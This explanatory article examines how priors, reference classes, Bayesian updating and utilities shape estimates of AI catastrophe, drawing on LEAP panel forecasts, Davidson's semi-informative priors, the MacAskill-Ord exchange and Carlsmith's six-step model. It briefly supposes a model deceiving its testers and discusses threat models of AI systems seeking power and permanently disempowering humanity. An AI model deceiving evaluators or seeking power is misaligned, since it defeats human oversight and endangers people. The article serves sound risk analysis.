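# How Priors and Utilities Enter Estimates of AI Catastrophe

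## What a probability of AI catastrophe means

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. People differ on what counts as a catastrophe. Some mean that everyone dies, others that a large share of humanity dies, and others that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. The name began as an in-joke in online "rationalist" circles in the late 2000s, according to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay hostile to such estimates. It became widely known after researchers signed an open letter about the dangers of AI in 2023.

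Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe vary widely. The Cosmos Institute lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, at 95 to 100%, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20%, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen at zero. No AI system has caused a disaster on this scale, so the probability can't be calculated from past frequency. Each number therefore depends on a person's judgements about the starting probability, the steps that could lead to disaster, and what counts as a catastrophe. Judgement also enters through the wording of the question and, in a survey, the method of combining answers. Using the number to make a decision requires a further judgement of how bad the catastrophe would be.

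### Three routes to a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the ways to arrive at such a probability. Existential risk here means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt found from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. Insurers likewise price a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The set of past cases is called the reference class, and choosing it takes some judgement even here. Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that the choice of data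 might change an estimate of accident risk by about 20%, an error insurers can tolerate.

Another way is to derive the probability from a trusted model. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon. Astronomers can use a model to estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises, so they can extend the curve to larger impacts that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Together, the curve and the test data give a probability for an event without precedent. This works because the system is purely physical.

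The remaining way is to state a credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1 that a person reaches by weighing whatever they know.

Estimates of AI catastrophe are credences because neither reference classes nor models can supply the probability. Proposed reference classes include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass casualties. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it, which is where they see most of the uncertainty. They concede that uniqueness comes in degrees. A Greek exit from the euro had no precedent, but Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has argued that it belonged to wider classes such as failed negotiations or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor consider human extinction from AI much more unusual than that. Some researchers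 have modelled how much computation a human-level AI would need by assuming that it would match the human brain, but even if that assumption holds, it doesn't show whether people could control such an AI.

A credence can still draw on counts and fragments of models, but it lacks a procedure that a second person could follow to get the same number. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such numbers therefore shouldn't be grounds for government policy, because a state that restricts what people may do owes them a justification. They stand by this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, which AI as Normal Technology reissued in 2026 with a new introduction. They also call quantified forecasting good in general, and Narayanan advises one of the panels whose figures appear below.

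Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, answers the complaint about subjectivity on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. She points out that a given company cannot go bankrupt often enough for anyone to count, yet investors do not dismiss the possibility as speculation. They guess, and their guesses go into a share price that everyone treats as a hard number. The example shows that a probability can be useful without coming from a formal method, but the parallel is weaker than it looks. Analysts have long records of other companies' defaults, and investors who guess badly lose money within months or years, while people who misjudge the year 2100 face no such penalty.

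### What coherence requires

If a credence is only a degree of belief, why should it obey the mathematics of probability? Under the axioms, every probability lies between 0 and 1, a certainty has probability 1, and the probabilities of two claims that cannot both be true add up to the probability that one or the other is true. Frank Ramsey, in "Truth and Probability" (written in 1926), and Bruno de Finetti, in the 1930s, defended these rules with an argument about bets.

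Suppose someone has a credence of 30% that an event will happen and 80% that it won't. A ticket that pays $100 if the event happens is then worth $30 to them, and a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't is worth $80. They will buy both for $110. Exactly one ticket pays, so they lose $10 whatever happens. If their credences were 30% and 60%, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from them for $90 and collect $100. A person is open to a set of bets that guarantees a loss exactly when their credences break the probability axioms.

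Money is an awkward measure of value, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so the argument is best understood as a test of whether a person's valuations are consistent. Leonard Savage made this explicit in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He imposed conditions on preferences between actions, for example, that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. He proved that a person who meets all the conditions chooses as if they had a single set of probabilities and a scale of values, and always picked the action with the highest average value, weighted by those probabilities.

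Coherence requires little more than consistency. A person can coherently give AI catastrophe a probability of 95% or 5%, as long as they give the remainder to no catastrophe. The Cosmos Institute's main objection to P(doom) starts from the correct observation that no rule of the framework decides between the two. But the essay goes too far when it concludes that such a number is uninformative about the world, because evidence can support a credence well or poorly, and the rule for taking evidence into account is exact.

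### How evidence moves a credence

That rule is Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The credence a person holds before considering a piece of evidence is their prior, and the credence they hold afterwards is their posterior. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

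The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

In an example with invented numbers, a person assigns a 5% probability to an AI catastrophe this century. A laboratory then reports that one of its models deceived its testers. The person thinks such a report had a 60% chance of appearing if the world is heading for catastrophe and a 20% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so odds of 1 to 19 become 3 to 19, a probability of 3 in 22, or about 14%.

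A colleague who agrees entirely about the evidence but started at 0.1%, odds of 1 to 999, would also triple their odds, to 3 to 999, giving a posterior of about 0.3%. The first person's odds are about 53 times the second's both before and after the report. To reach 50% from their priors, the first person needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 and the second needs 999. Enough shared evidence would bring their estimates together, but there is little evidence about an event that has never happened, so the choice of prior matters more here than it does in medicine or insurance.

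The rule also shows the problem with estimates of 0% and 100%. Zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no discovery could change the mind of someone who means it literally, and the same is true of a literal 100%. The Cosmos Institute calls Andreessen's zero a logical impossibility, but the axioms of probability allow a credence of zero.

### From a credence to a decision

A probability does not by itself recommend anything. The standard way to connect it to a choice is expected utility. A utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is in the eyes of whoever is deciding, and the expected utility of an action is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up. With two outcomes, and p as the probability of catastrophe, this gives:

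expected utility = p × utility of catastrophe + (1 − p) × utility of no catastrophe

A government deciding whether to permit the release of a powerful AI system might set the utility of refusing at 0, of a release that goes well at +10, and of a release that ends in catastrophe at −1,000. If its credence in catastrophe is 2%, the expected utility of release is 0.02 × (−1,000) + 0.98 × 10 = −10.2, so it should refuse. At a credence of 0.5%, the expected utility is +4.95, so it should permit the release. It should also permit the release if its credence is 2% but it rates catastrophe at −100, which gives an expected utility of +7.8. Two officials can therefore agree on the probability and disagree about the decision, or the reverse, and an observer who sees only the decision cannot tell whether the probability or the utilities led to it.

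### A fully specified forecast

Geoffrey Hinton recently called a P(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford (2026) discusses the remark in *The problem with P(doom)*, a Financial Times column, and recalls Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts, which is to tie them to something measurable and set a deadline. For AI, the condition under which the forecast holds matters just as much.

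The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, supplies all three. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock works with, runs the panel. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has over 330 experts (computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy specialists) and 60 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the ninth round of questions, Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

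The event is a catastrophe caused by AI that kills, within five years, more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period, or over 800 million at today's population. The deadlines are 2030, 2050 and 2100. The condition is the pace of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) later gave the experts' unconditional medians. The superforecasters' medians come from a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr published in Greek.

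| Median forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no condition | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The institute summarizes the effect of rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That fits 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. "The experts' risk of AI catastrophe" could therefore mean 0.08% or 10%, depending on the date and the condition, even though the same people are estimating the risk of the same event.

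One person's conditional and overall probabilities must be consistent with each other. If someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and thinks these are the only two possibilities, their overall probability must lie between those figures. An overall probability of 5% would mean that they give rapid progress a 37.5% chance. The panel's medians need not be consistent in this way, because the median expert may be a different person on each question.

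Even a carefully specified question can be read in different ways. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post about an earlier wave, argues that the slow scenario in that wave already described something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. If Wave 9's respondents pictured something similar, the 2% is a forecast for a world with very strong AI, and there is no forecast for a world in which progress stalls. The cause of the deaths is also open to interpretation. Some panelists wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every path to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others treated the non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

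A probability of catastrophe also depends on whether it includes people's efforts to prevent one. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the chance that a large asteroid destroys humanity is lower if the forecast includes the attempt to divert it, so a low figure is no reason to cancel the attempt. With AI, even describing a world without precautions is hard, because getting a system to do what its makers want is part of building a product. LEAP's figures include whatever response the forecasters expect, and some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before the death toll reached 10% of humanity.

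Probabilities from different surveys are comparable only if the surveys ask about the same event. The experts who gave 2% by 2050 in Wave 9 gave a median of 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the same date. The 272 experts consulted in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put 18 of 24 AI risks above a 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes by 2030, but the threshold for "catastrophic" was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

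Differences in definition do not explain all the disagreement. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. That outcome would be included in LEAP's event, the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. His estimate therefore implies a probability above 10% for that event, at least five times the median expert's figure.

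In the institute's earlier exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, people gave widely different answers to the same question. The median AI expert put the probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3%, but a quarter of the AI experts said 0.25% or less and a quarter said 12% or more. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money offered for succeeding, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the forecasts mostly reflect the priors participants started with.

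## Where the starting probability comes from

If forecasts of AI catastrophe mostly reflect people's priors, it matters a lot where those priors come from. Someone who wants more than a hunch can look for similar cases in the past, treat the possible outcomes as equally likely, or count how many times the event could have happened but didn't. Each method requires a choice that the method itself doesn't settle, and that choice can change the estimate a thousandfold.

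### Past cases

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms people across the full range of mental tasks. He believed this was the first attempt to do so. For each class, he estimated how often something comparable had led to extinction or a similarly serious failure, and what that rate implies for the first fifty years of such an AI.

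| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a more capable species arrived | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that might have seemed to threaten extinction | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with a serious defect (recalled cars, withdrawn drugs) | near 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Harm from AI systems so far, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
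| Other extinction threats (asteroids, supernovae, bioterrorism) | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |

The species class draws on a common analogy in arguments about AI risk. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their fate depends on people because people are cleverer, and a superhuman AI might stand to humans as humans stand to gorillas. Freitas-Groff started with megafauna, the largest land animals. About half of their species died out between roughly 38,000 and 2,000 BCE, after humans arrived, which would give a prior of 50%. But humans aren't the only intelligent species, and the other great apes have, as far as he knows, driven no species to extinction. Averaging the losses over the eight living species of great ape gives 6.25%, and averaging them over about 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. All three calculations use the same extinctions, so the prior falls by a factor of 450 only because of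 a decision about which newcomers count as intelligent.

Freitas-Groff also had to decide how fast an AI would act. If it moved at the pace of a biological species, it would do almost nothing in its first fifty years. If its pace depended on how much computation it performs, it could fit the equivalent of human prehistory into that time. He gives each possibility half the weight.

Inventions look like a more natural reference class for AI, but no invention has ever caused human extinction, and a rate of zero is useless as a prior. He therefore used a formula that starts from an even chance and lowers it with every harmless case. After n threatening inventions without an extinction, the chance that the next one causes extinction is 1/(2n + 2). To get n, he went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could imagine a path to extinction. Grouping them into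 categories gave about nine, for a prior of 5%, while counting them individually gave about 81, for a prior of 0.6%. This record rules out very little, because even if each of the nine categories had carried a 40% chance of ending humanity, there would have been a 1% chance of surviving all nine.

Across all the classes, his prior for human extinction by 2070 runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with a mean of "~0.03%-4%". The two ends of that mean come from averaging the same data in two ways, and they differ by a factor of more than a hundred. An ordinary weighted average gives 3.75%. A geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the odds together and takes a root, gives 0.032%, because very low estimates pull it down much further.

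The figures for control are higher. An AI could control much of the world without killing anyone, so Freitas-Groff also asked what share of resources earlier newcomers captured. Humans use about half the world's land, and government spending is about 44% of US GDP. From such cases and trends in automation, he estimates that a superhuman AI would control 5 to 60% of current human resources, with means of about 16 to 26%. He places the probability of existential catastrophe between the extinction and control ranges. Existential catastrophe includes permanent loss of control as well as extinction, but AI could also run much of the economy in a way that leaves people better off.

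Freitas-Groff treats the share of resources in the control figures as a prior for how much of the future's value AI would determine. Reading that share as a P(doom) would be a mistake. A government that spends 44% of GDP, for example, does not have a 44% chance of taking over the country.

### The objection that no class fits

Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these classes bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In AI as Normal Technology, they write that a forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the event. The resemblance is nearly perfect for coin tosses, good for car accidents, looser for geopolitics and, in their view, too weak to be useful for AI extinction.

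Freitas-Groff defends the species class. Although the hunting and disease that killed megafauna seem to have little to do with software, he considers them instances of a wider pattern in which a species expands and uses what it finds without regard to its neighbours. An AI with large goals might do the same. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on a theory about how intelligent agents behave, and anyone who doubts that theory has no reason to think these extinctions are informative about AI.

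The reference classes can also mislead in predictable directions. Rates for asteroids and supernovae are probably too low a benchmark, since accidents seldom kill everybody and an AI pursuing a goal might do so deliberately. These rates may also be underestimates because people can only count past natural catastrophes on a planet where none has killed them all. But scientists have vetted the asteroid threat far more thoroughly than the AI threat, so a sceptic could argue that the AI figure should be lower than the asteroid rate.

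Another complaint is that this method ends in "reference-class tennis", where each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. In his view, the more people rely on what humans did to other animals, the more they should worry about AI.

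Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even ordinary events have no single correct reference class, and that analysts choose one by intuition. An insurer has to choose whether to group a driver with others in her city, others her age or others who own her make of car. So the use of judgement alone can't disqualify the AI estimates, but it affects them far more. The insurer's choice might move an accident risk by 20%, while Freitas-Groff's choices move extinction risk by a factor of about 1,700. With a spread that wide, no single figure from the exercise deserves much trust as a forecast, though the exercise is still useful for finding out what someone's number depends on.

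### Treating outcomes as equally likely

Someone without a convincing class of past cases might assign equal probability to each outcome, on the grounds that they have no reason to think one more likely than another. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference. It works for a die because the six faces are physically alike. The future of AI has no such natural division into outcomes, so someone has to choose how to divide it.

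Someone who knows nothing about how AI will turn out might give every outcome the same probability. If they list two outcomes, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", each gets 50%. An equally ignorant person might list four: AI progress stalls, AI remains a useful tool, people build superhuman AI and stay in charge of it, or there is a catastrophe. Catastrophe then gets 25%. A third person might keep that list but split catastrophe into extinction and permanent loss of control, since these are different events. Each of the five outcomes then gets 20%, so catastrophe gets 40%. The estimates differ because the three people divided the outcomes differently, even though none of them knew more about AI than the others. Each estimate is coherent on its own, but one person cannot coherently hold all three.

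The same thing happens with a sliding scale. Someone who doesn't know how dangerous AI is might treat every level of danger between 0 and 100% as equally likely. Their overall probability of catastrophe is then the average, 50%. They might instead treat every order of magnitude from one in a million to 100% as equally likely, so that the danger is as likely to lie between one in a million and one in 100,000 as between 10% and 100%. The average is then about 7%, and the danger has an even chance of being below 0.1%. Both approaches seem to assume no knowledge, but preferring one of them requires some knowledge of what sort of quantity the danger is.

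### Counting the times it has not happened

Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that uses a little more information. He imagined someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far, and asked how likely it is to rise tomorrow. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises in N days, the probability of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

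The rule works equally well for an event that has never happened. After n trials without it, the chance that the next trial also passes without it is (n + 1)/(n + 2), the chance for the trial after that is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. In the product of these fractions nearly everything cancels. The chance of getting through m more trials safely is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), and so:

chance of at least one event in the next m trials = m/(n + m + 1)

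The formula takes only two numbers, but someone has to define what counts as a trial. The figures below illustrate the arithmetic for the period to 2100 and are not anyone's forecast.

| What counts as a trial | Trials so far (n) | Trials to 2100 (m) | Chance of catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of AI research | 70 | 74 | 51% |
| A major technological transition | 10 | 1 | 8% |
| A year of human existence | 300,000 | 74 | 0.025% |

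The highest estimate is about 2,000 times the lowest, and the method in each row has an obvious fault. Counting years of AI research treats the programs of the 1960s as if they could have ended the world. Counting years of human existence includes nearly 300,000 years in which no AI existed, so surviving them is not evidence that AI is safe. Counting transitions requires deciding that there were ten and that AI will be exactly one more.

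Dividing the same period into shorter intervals hardly changes the result. With months instead of years, n is 840, m is 888 and the chance is still 51%. The starting date matters much more. If serious AI research began in 2000, n is 26 years and the chance is 73%.

A deeper fault is the rule's opening assumption that the event has a 50% chance of happening on the first trial. An observer applying the rule in 1956, when the field of AI began, would have had to give even odds to an AI catastrophe within a year.

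*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, develops a more defensible version of Laplace's rule to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what a person should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody had succeeded yet. Laplace's rule gives such a person a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thought this too high because the rule starts with a 50% chance of success on the first trial. He replaced the rule's hidden assumptions with four inputs that the user must set: the probability of success on the first trial, how quickly failures should lower that probability, the date from which to count, and what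 a trial is.

The first-trial probability matters most. If the chance of success in the first year is 1 in X, then with Davidson's preferred speed of updating, the chance in the next m years after n failed years is m/(n + m + X − 1). Laplace's rule is the case X = 2. Davidson chose X by looking at classes such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and favoured values between 100 and 1,000. With X = 300, 64 failed years and 16 years to go, the chance is 16/379, or about 4%.

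In this framework, decades of failure lower the probability of AGI surprisingly little. With X = 300, an observer in 1956 would have given AGI about a 5% chance of arriving in the field's first 16 years, and 64 years without AGI lower the chance for the next 16 only to 4%. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 far below 5% must have expected, before AI research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

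He got higher figures when he counted effort instead of time. His central estimate for 2036 was 8% when he defined a trial as a given percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, and 15% when he defined it as a given percentage increase in computing power. Both were growing so fast that many trials would fall within a few years. He then combined the versions, giving some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and got 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18%. For 2100 he got 20%, with a range of 5 to 35%. He set the weights by intuition and says that other people using his framework would get different results.

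These are probabilities of AGI, and a catastrophe needs further steps. The formula could be applied directly to catastrophe, but the result would then depend almost entirely on the choice of X. After 70 years without a catastrophe, X = 300 gives a 17% probability of one by 2100, while X = 10,000 gives 0.7%. Davidson could choose X for AGI by looking at how long other ambitious technologies took to build, but a person choosing X for catastrophe must again look for a reference class.

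### Whether this century is special

Another approach to the prior comes from a dispute between two Oxford philosophers. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill (2019) asked how likely it is that our century is the most influential, meaning the one in which resources spent directly on improving the long-run future do the most good.

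One well-known account of AI risk implies that we live at, or close to, the most influential time in history. MacAskill calls it the Value Lock-In view in a later working paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), and associates it with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this view, an AI that can improve its own intelligence might outstrip the rest of humanity within days or weeks. The values of whoever controls it, or its own values if nobody does, would then determine the whole future of civilisation. MacAskill argues that anyone who finds it incredible that they live at the most influential time in history should also doubt this account.

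MacAskill did not find it believable that ours is the most influential century, because the prior probability is so low. He took a trillion years as an early estimate for the end of the universe's habitable period and gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of surviving that long, which gives an expected one million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for ours is 1 in a million. If only the first tenth are candidates, it is 1 in 100,000. Raising that to 10% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. He estimates that a clinical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a ratio of about 3.

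MacAskill also didn't think the arguments about AI come near that figure. People who lived through the rise of Christianity, the Reformation or the world wars would also have had impressive reasons to think their time was decisive. Suppose such reasons are certain to appear if this is the most influential century, and have a 1% chance of appearing if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000. MacAskill's final credence was between 0.1% and 1%, though he called the interval "very made-up and very unstable".

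Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, replied in a comment on the post that the prior largely determined the conclusion and was the wrong one. The future has no clear end, so MacAskill had to pick one, and the answer depends on his choice. Ord would let the probability decline with time, because extinction or a permanent lock-in of values can happen only once, and an early occurrence rules out later ones. If such an event has the same unknown chance in every century, Laplace's rule applies. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the prior for this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers a variant called the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to chances near 0 or 1 and puts the probability at 1 in 4,000.

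Ord then thought it better to measure history in lives than in years, because events result from what people do. Roughly a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the next century is a far larger share of history by lives than by years. This raises the prior to 5%, or 2.5% with the Jeffreys version, which is thousands of times MacAskill's figure. Updating the 5% prior with MacAskill's likelihood ratio of 100 would give 84%.

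MacAskill and Ord both appeal to indifference, but MacAskill spreads the probability evenly over centuries, while Ord's method amounts to spreading it evenly over orders of magnitude of time, so that the first ten centuries together are as likely to contain the event as the next ninety. Ord added that anyone unsure which is right should end up with a prior far above MacAskill's. Someone who gives Ord's 5% a one-in-ten chance of being the right prior has an overall prior of at least 0.5%, which is 500 times MacAskill's 1 in 100,000.

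MacAskill raised several objections in the same exchange. One was that the rule gives absurd answers to similar questions. Under it, the first person ever born should have put a 50% chance on being the strongest person who would ever live, even knowing that billions would follow. Its probabilities can also add up to less than 1. If there will only ever be three people, one of them must be the most influential, but the rule gives them a total probability of 3/4. The answer also changes with the starting point, which could be the origin of our species, of mammals or of industry.

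He also pointed out that the rule can be applied to a lock-in of values in general, or separately to a lock-in of fascist values, Kantian values, and so on. It gives each specific lock-in the same probability as the general one. The problem with dividing outcomes recurs here, since a long enough list of specific lock-ins makes it nearly certain that one will happen this century.

Ord answered the strongest-person objection by saying he would use the rule only where an early event prevents later ones, or where nobody knows how many people there will be. Extinction and lock-in fit that description, but physical strength in a population of known size does not. For long lists of events, he proposed that a person first estimate the period in which they would expect each event to have an even chance of happening, then use the rule only to account for the time that has passed. This is sensible,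 but like Davidson's approach, it depends on judgement for a starting figure that the rule can't supply.

Ord objected that MacAskill's method, by assuming a very long future, makes extinction or lock-in in the coming century almost impossible before anyone has looked at the evidence. Another commenter similarly argued that a uniform prior would have made it extremely unlikely that people would reach the Moon so early in the history of the species. Someone else replied that Ord's prior has the opposite fault, since it would have made it unlikely that such events would take as long as they did.

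By the end the two had moved somewhat closer. MacAskill accepted that earlier people are more likely to be influential, but he thought a prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude went too far. Ord said the remaining question was how fast the probability declines, and that he wasn't sure how to settle it. In the 2020 paper, MacAskill restated the claim in terms of people, namely that we are among the most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live, and still judged it quite unlikely.

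Ord's approach seems to fit AI catastrophe better, because a catastrophe either has happened or hasn't, while a century can be the most influential only in comparison with all the others. Under MacAskill's definition, a century in which an AI catastrophe was likely but nobody could prevent it would also not count as influential, so a low prior for influence is compatible with a substantial prior for disaster.

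### When evidence brings priors together

Enough shared evidence brings people with different priors closer together, but a small amount can first drive them further apart. Suppose one person starts at 0.1% and another at 20%, and both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, which is considerably stronger than MacAskill's clinical trial. The first person's odds rise from 1:999 to 10:999, a probability of about 1%. The second person's odds rise from 1:4 to 10:4, or about 71%. Both updated by the same factor, but the gap between them grew from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

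| Independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 10 | Person who started at 0.1% | Person who started at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 1 | 1% | 71% |
| 2 | 9% | 96% |
| 3 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 99% | over 99.9% |

The gap is wider still with two pieces of evidence, and it closes only with four or five. So if two camps move further apart after reading the same news, that doesn't show that either is being unreasonable, because Bayes' rule can widen the gap when the evidence is good but there isn't much of it.

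Two people's estimates converge only if neither starts at exactly 0 or 1, they agree at least roughly on the likelihood ratios, and the pieces of evidence are independent. Ten news stories about one experiment count as one piece of evidence. Insurers and election forecasters meet these conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that if a community of election forecasters leaned toward incumbents, everyone would know after a few elections.

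Unlike elections, an AI catastrophe can happen only once, and years without one are weak evidence that it won't happen. Suppose the second person spreads their 20% evenly over the 74 years to 2100. Ten years without a catastrophe then have a probability of 86% if one is coming by 2100 and 100% if none is. The likelihood ratio is 0.86, which lowers the 20% to about 18%, too small a change to persuade the second person that a sceptic is right.

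Indirect evidence, such as how AI systems behave in tests, arrives far more often, but people disagree about its likelihood ratio. Suppose again that a laboratory catches one of its models deceiving its testers. The person at 20% thinks such a discovery is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, and raises their estimate to 43%. The person at 0.1% thinks it is twice as likely in a world where laboratories find their problems in time, and lowers theirs to 0.05%. Months of argument and cash rewards for persuasion changed few minds in the 2022 tournament, as one would expect if the participants disagreed about likelihood ratios as well as priors.

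## Building an estimate from a chain of steps

A single prior for AI catastrophe bundles together several questions, such as whether anyone will build a dangerous system and whether people could stop it. A forecaster can instead estimate each step separately and multiply. The rule for three steps is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The word "given" matters because one step can change the probability of the next. Suppose it rains on half of all Saturdays and half of all Sundays. If the two days were unrelated, it would rain on both days in a quarter of weekends. But wet weather tends to last. If 80% of rainy Saturdays are followed by a rainy Sunday, the figure is 40%.

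### Carlsmith's six premises

The main example of this method for AI is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. He considers one danger, that by 2070 people lose control of AI systems that then permanently take power from humanity. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. He calls them APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

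| Step, given that all the earlier ones happen | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
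| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives strong incentives to build systems that plan for themselves only 80%, because collections of specialised tools might do the work instead. His 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems is a compromise, because developers select systems by how they behave in tests and don't directly control their aims, but testing should expose many problems, and companies have reasons not to release systems they distrust. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of humanity losing power altogether, so he gives that further step 40% as well. The last step partly involves values, and he admits he hasn't thought about it much.

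He rounded the product to 5% and would have added a point or two for scenarios that don't fit every step. For example, a system might seek power without having all three APS properties, or someone might build an APS system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. He gave no new credences for the separate steps, so a reader can't tell which of them changed.

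### How far the total moves

Small changes in each step compound. Raising the first five credences by ten percentage points each, and leaving the last at 95%, brings the total to 12%. Lowering them by ten points brings it to 1.8%. These totals differ by a factor of more than six, yet few people could say whether their credence in something like "strong incentives" is 70% or 80%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every step, he got a range from about 1% to about 40%. He also reports that his central estimate varied between 1 and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations on his mind.

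Some steps affect the total more than others. Being certain that the loss of power would be a catastrophe would raise it only from 5.1% to 5.4%, whereas being certain that safe systems are much harder to build would raise it to 12.8%. Someone who assumes that APS systems are coming and that companies want them can drop the first two steps, and Carlsmith's remaining credences then give about 10%.

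Open Philanthropy also asked other people to review the report and give their own credences, which Carlsmith published in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). The collection grew to twelve public reviews. Half of the twelve reviewers gave a total of 2% or less, and three gave 30% or more. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest total, 0.00002%, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, gave more than 77%. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment added the forecasts of 21 superforecasters.

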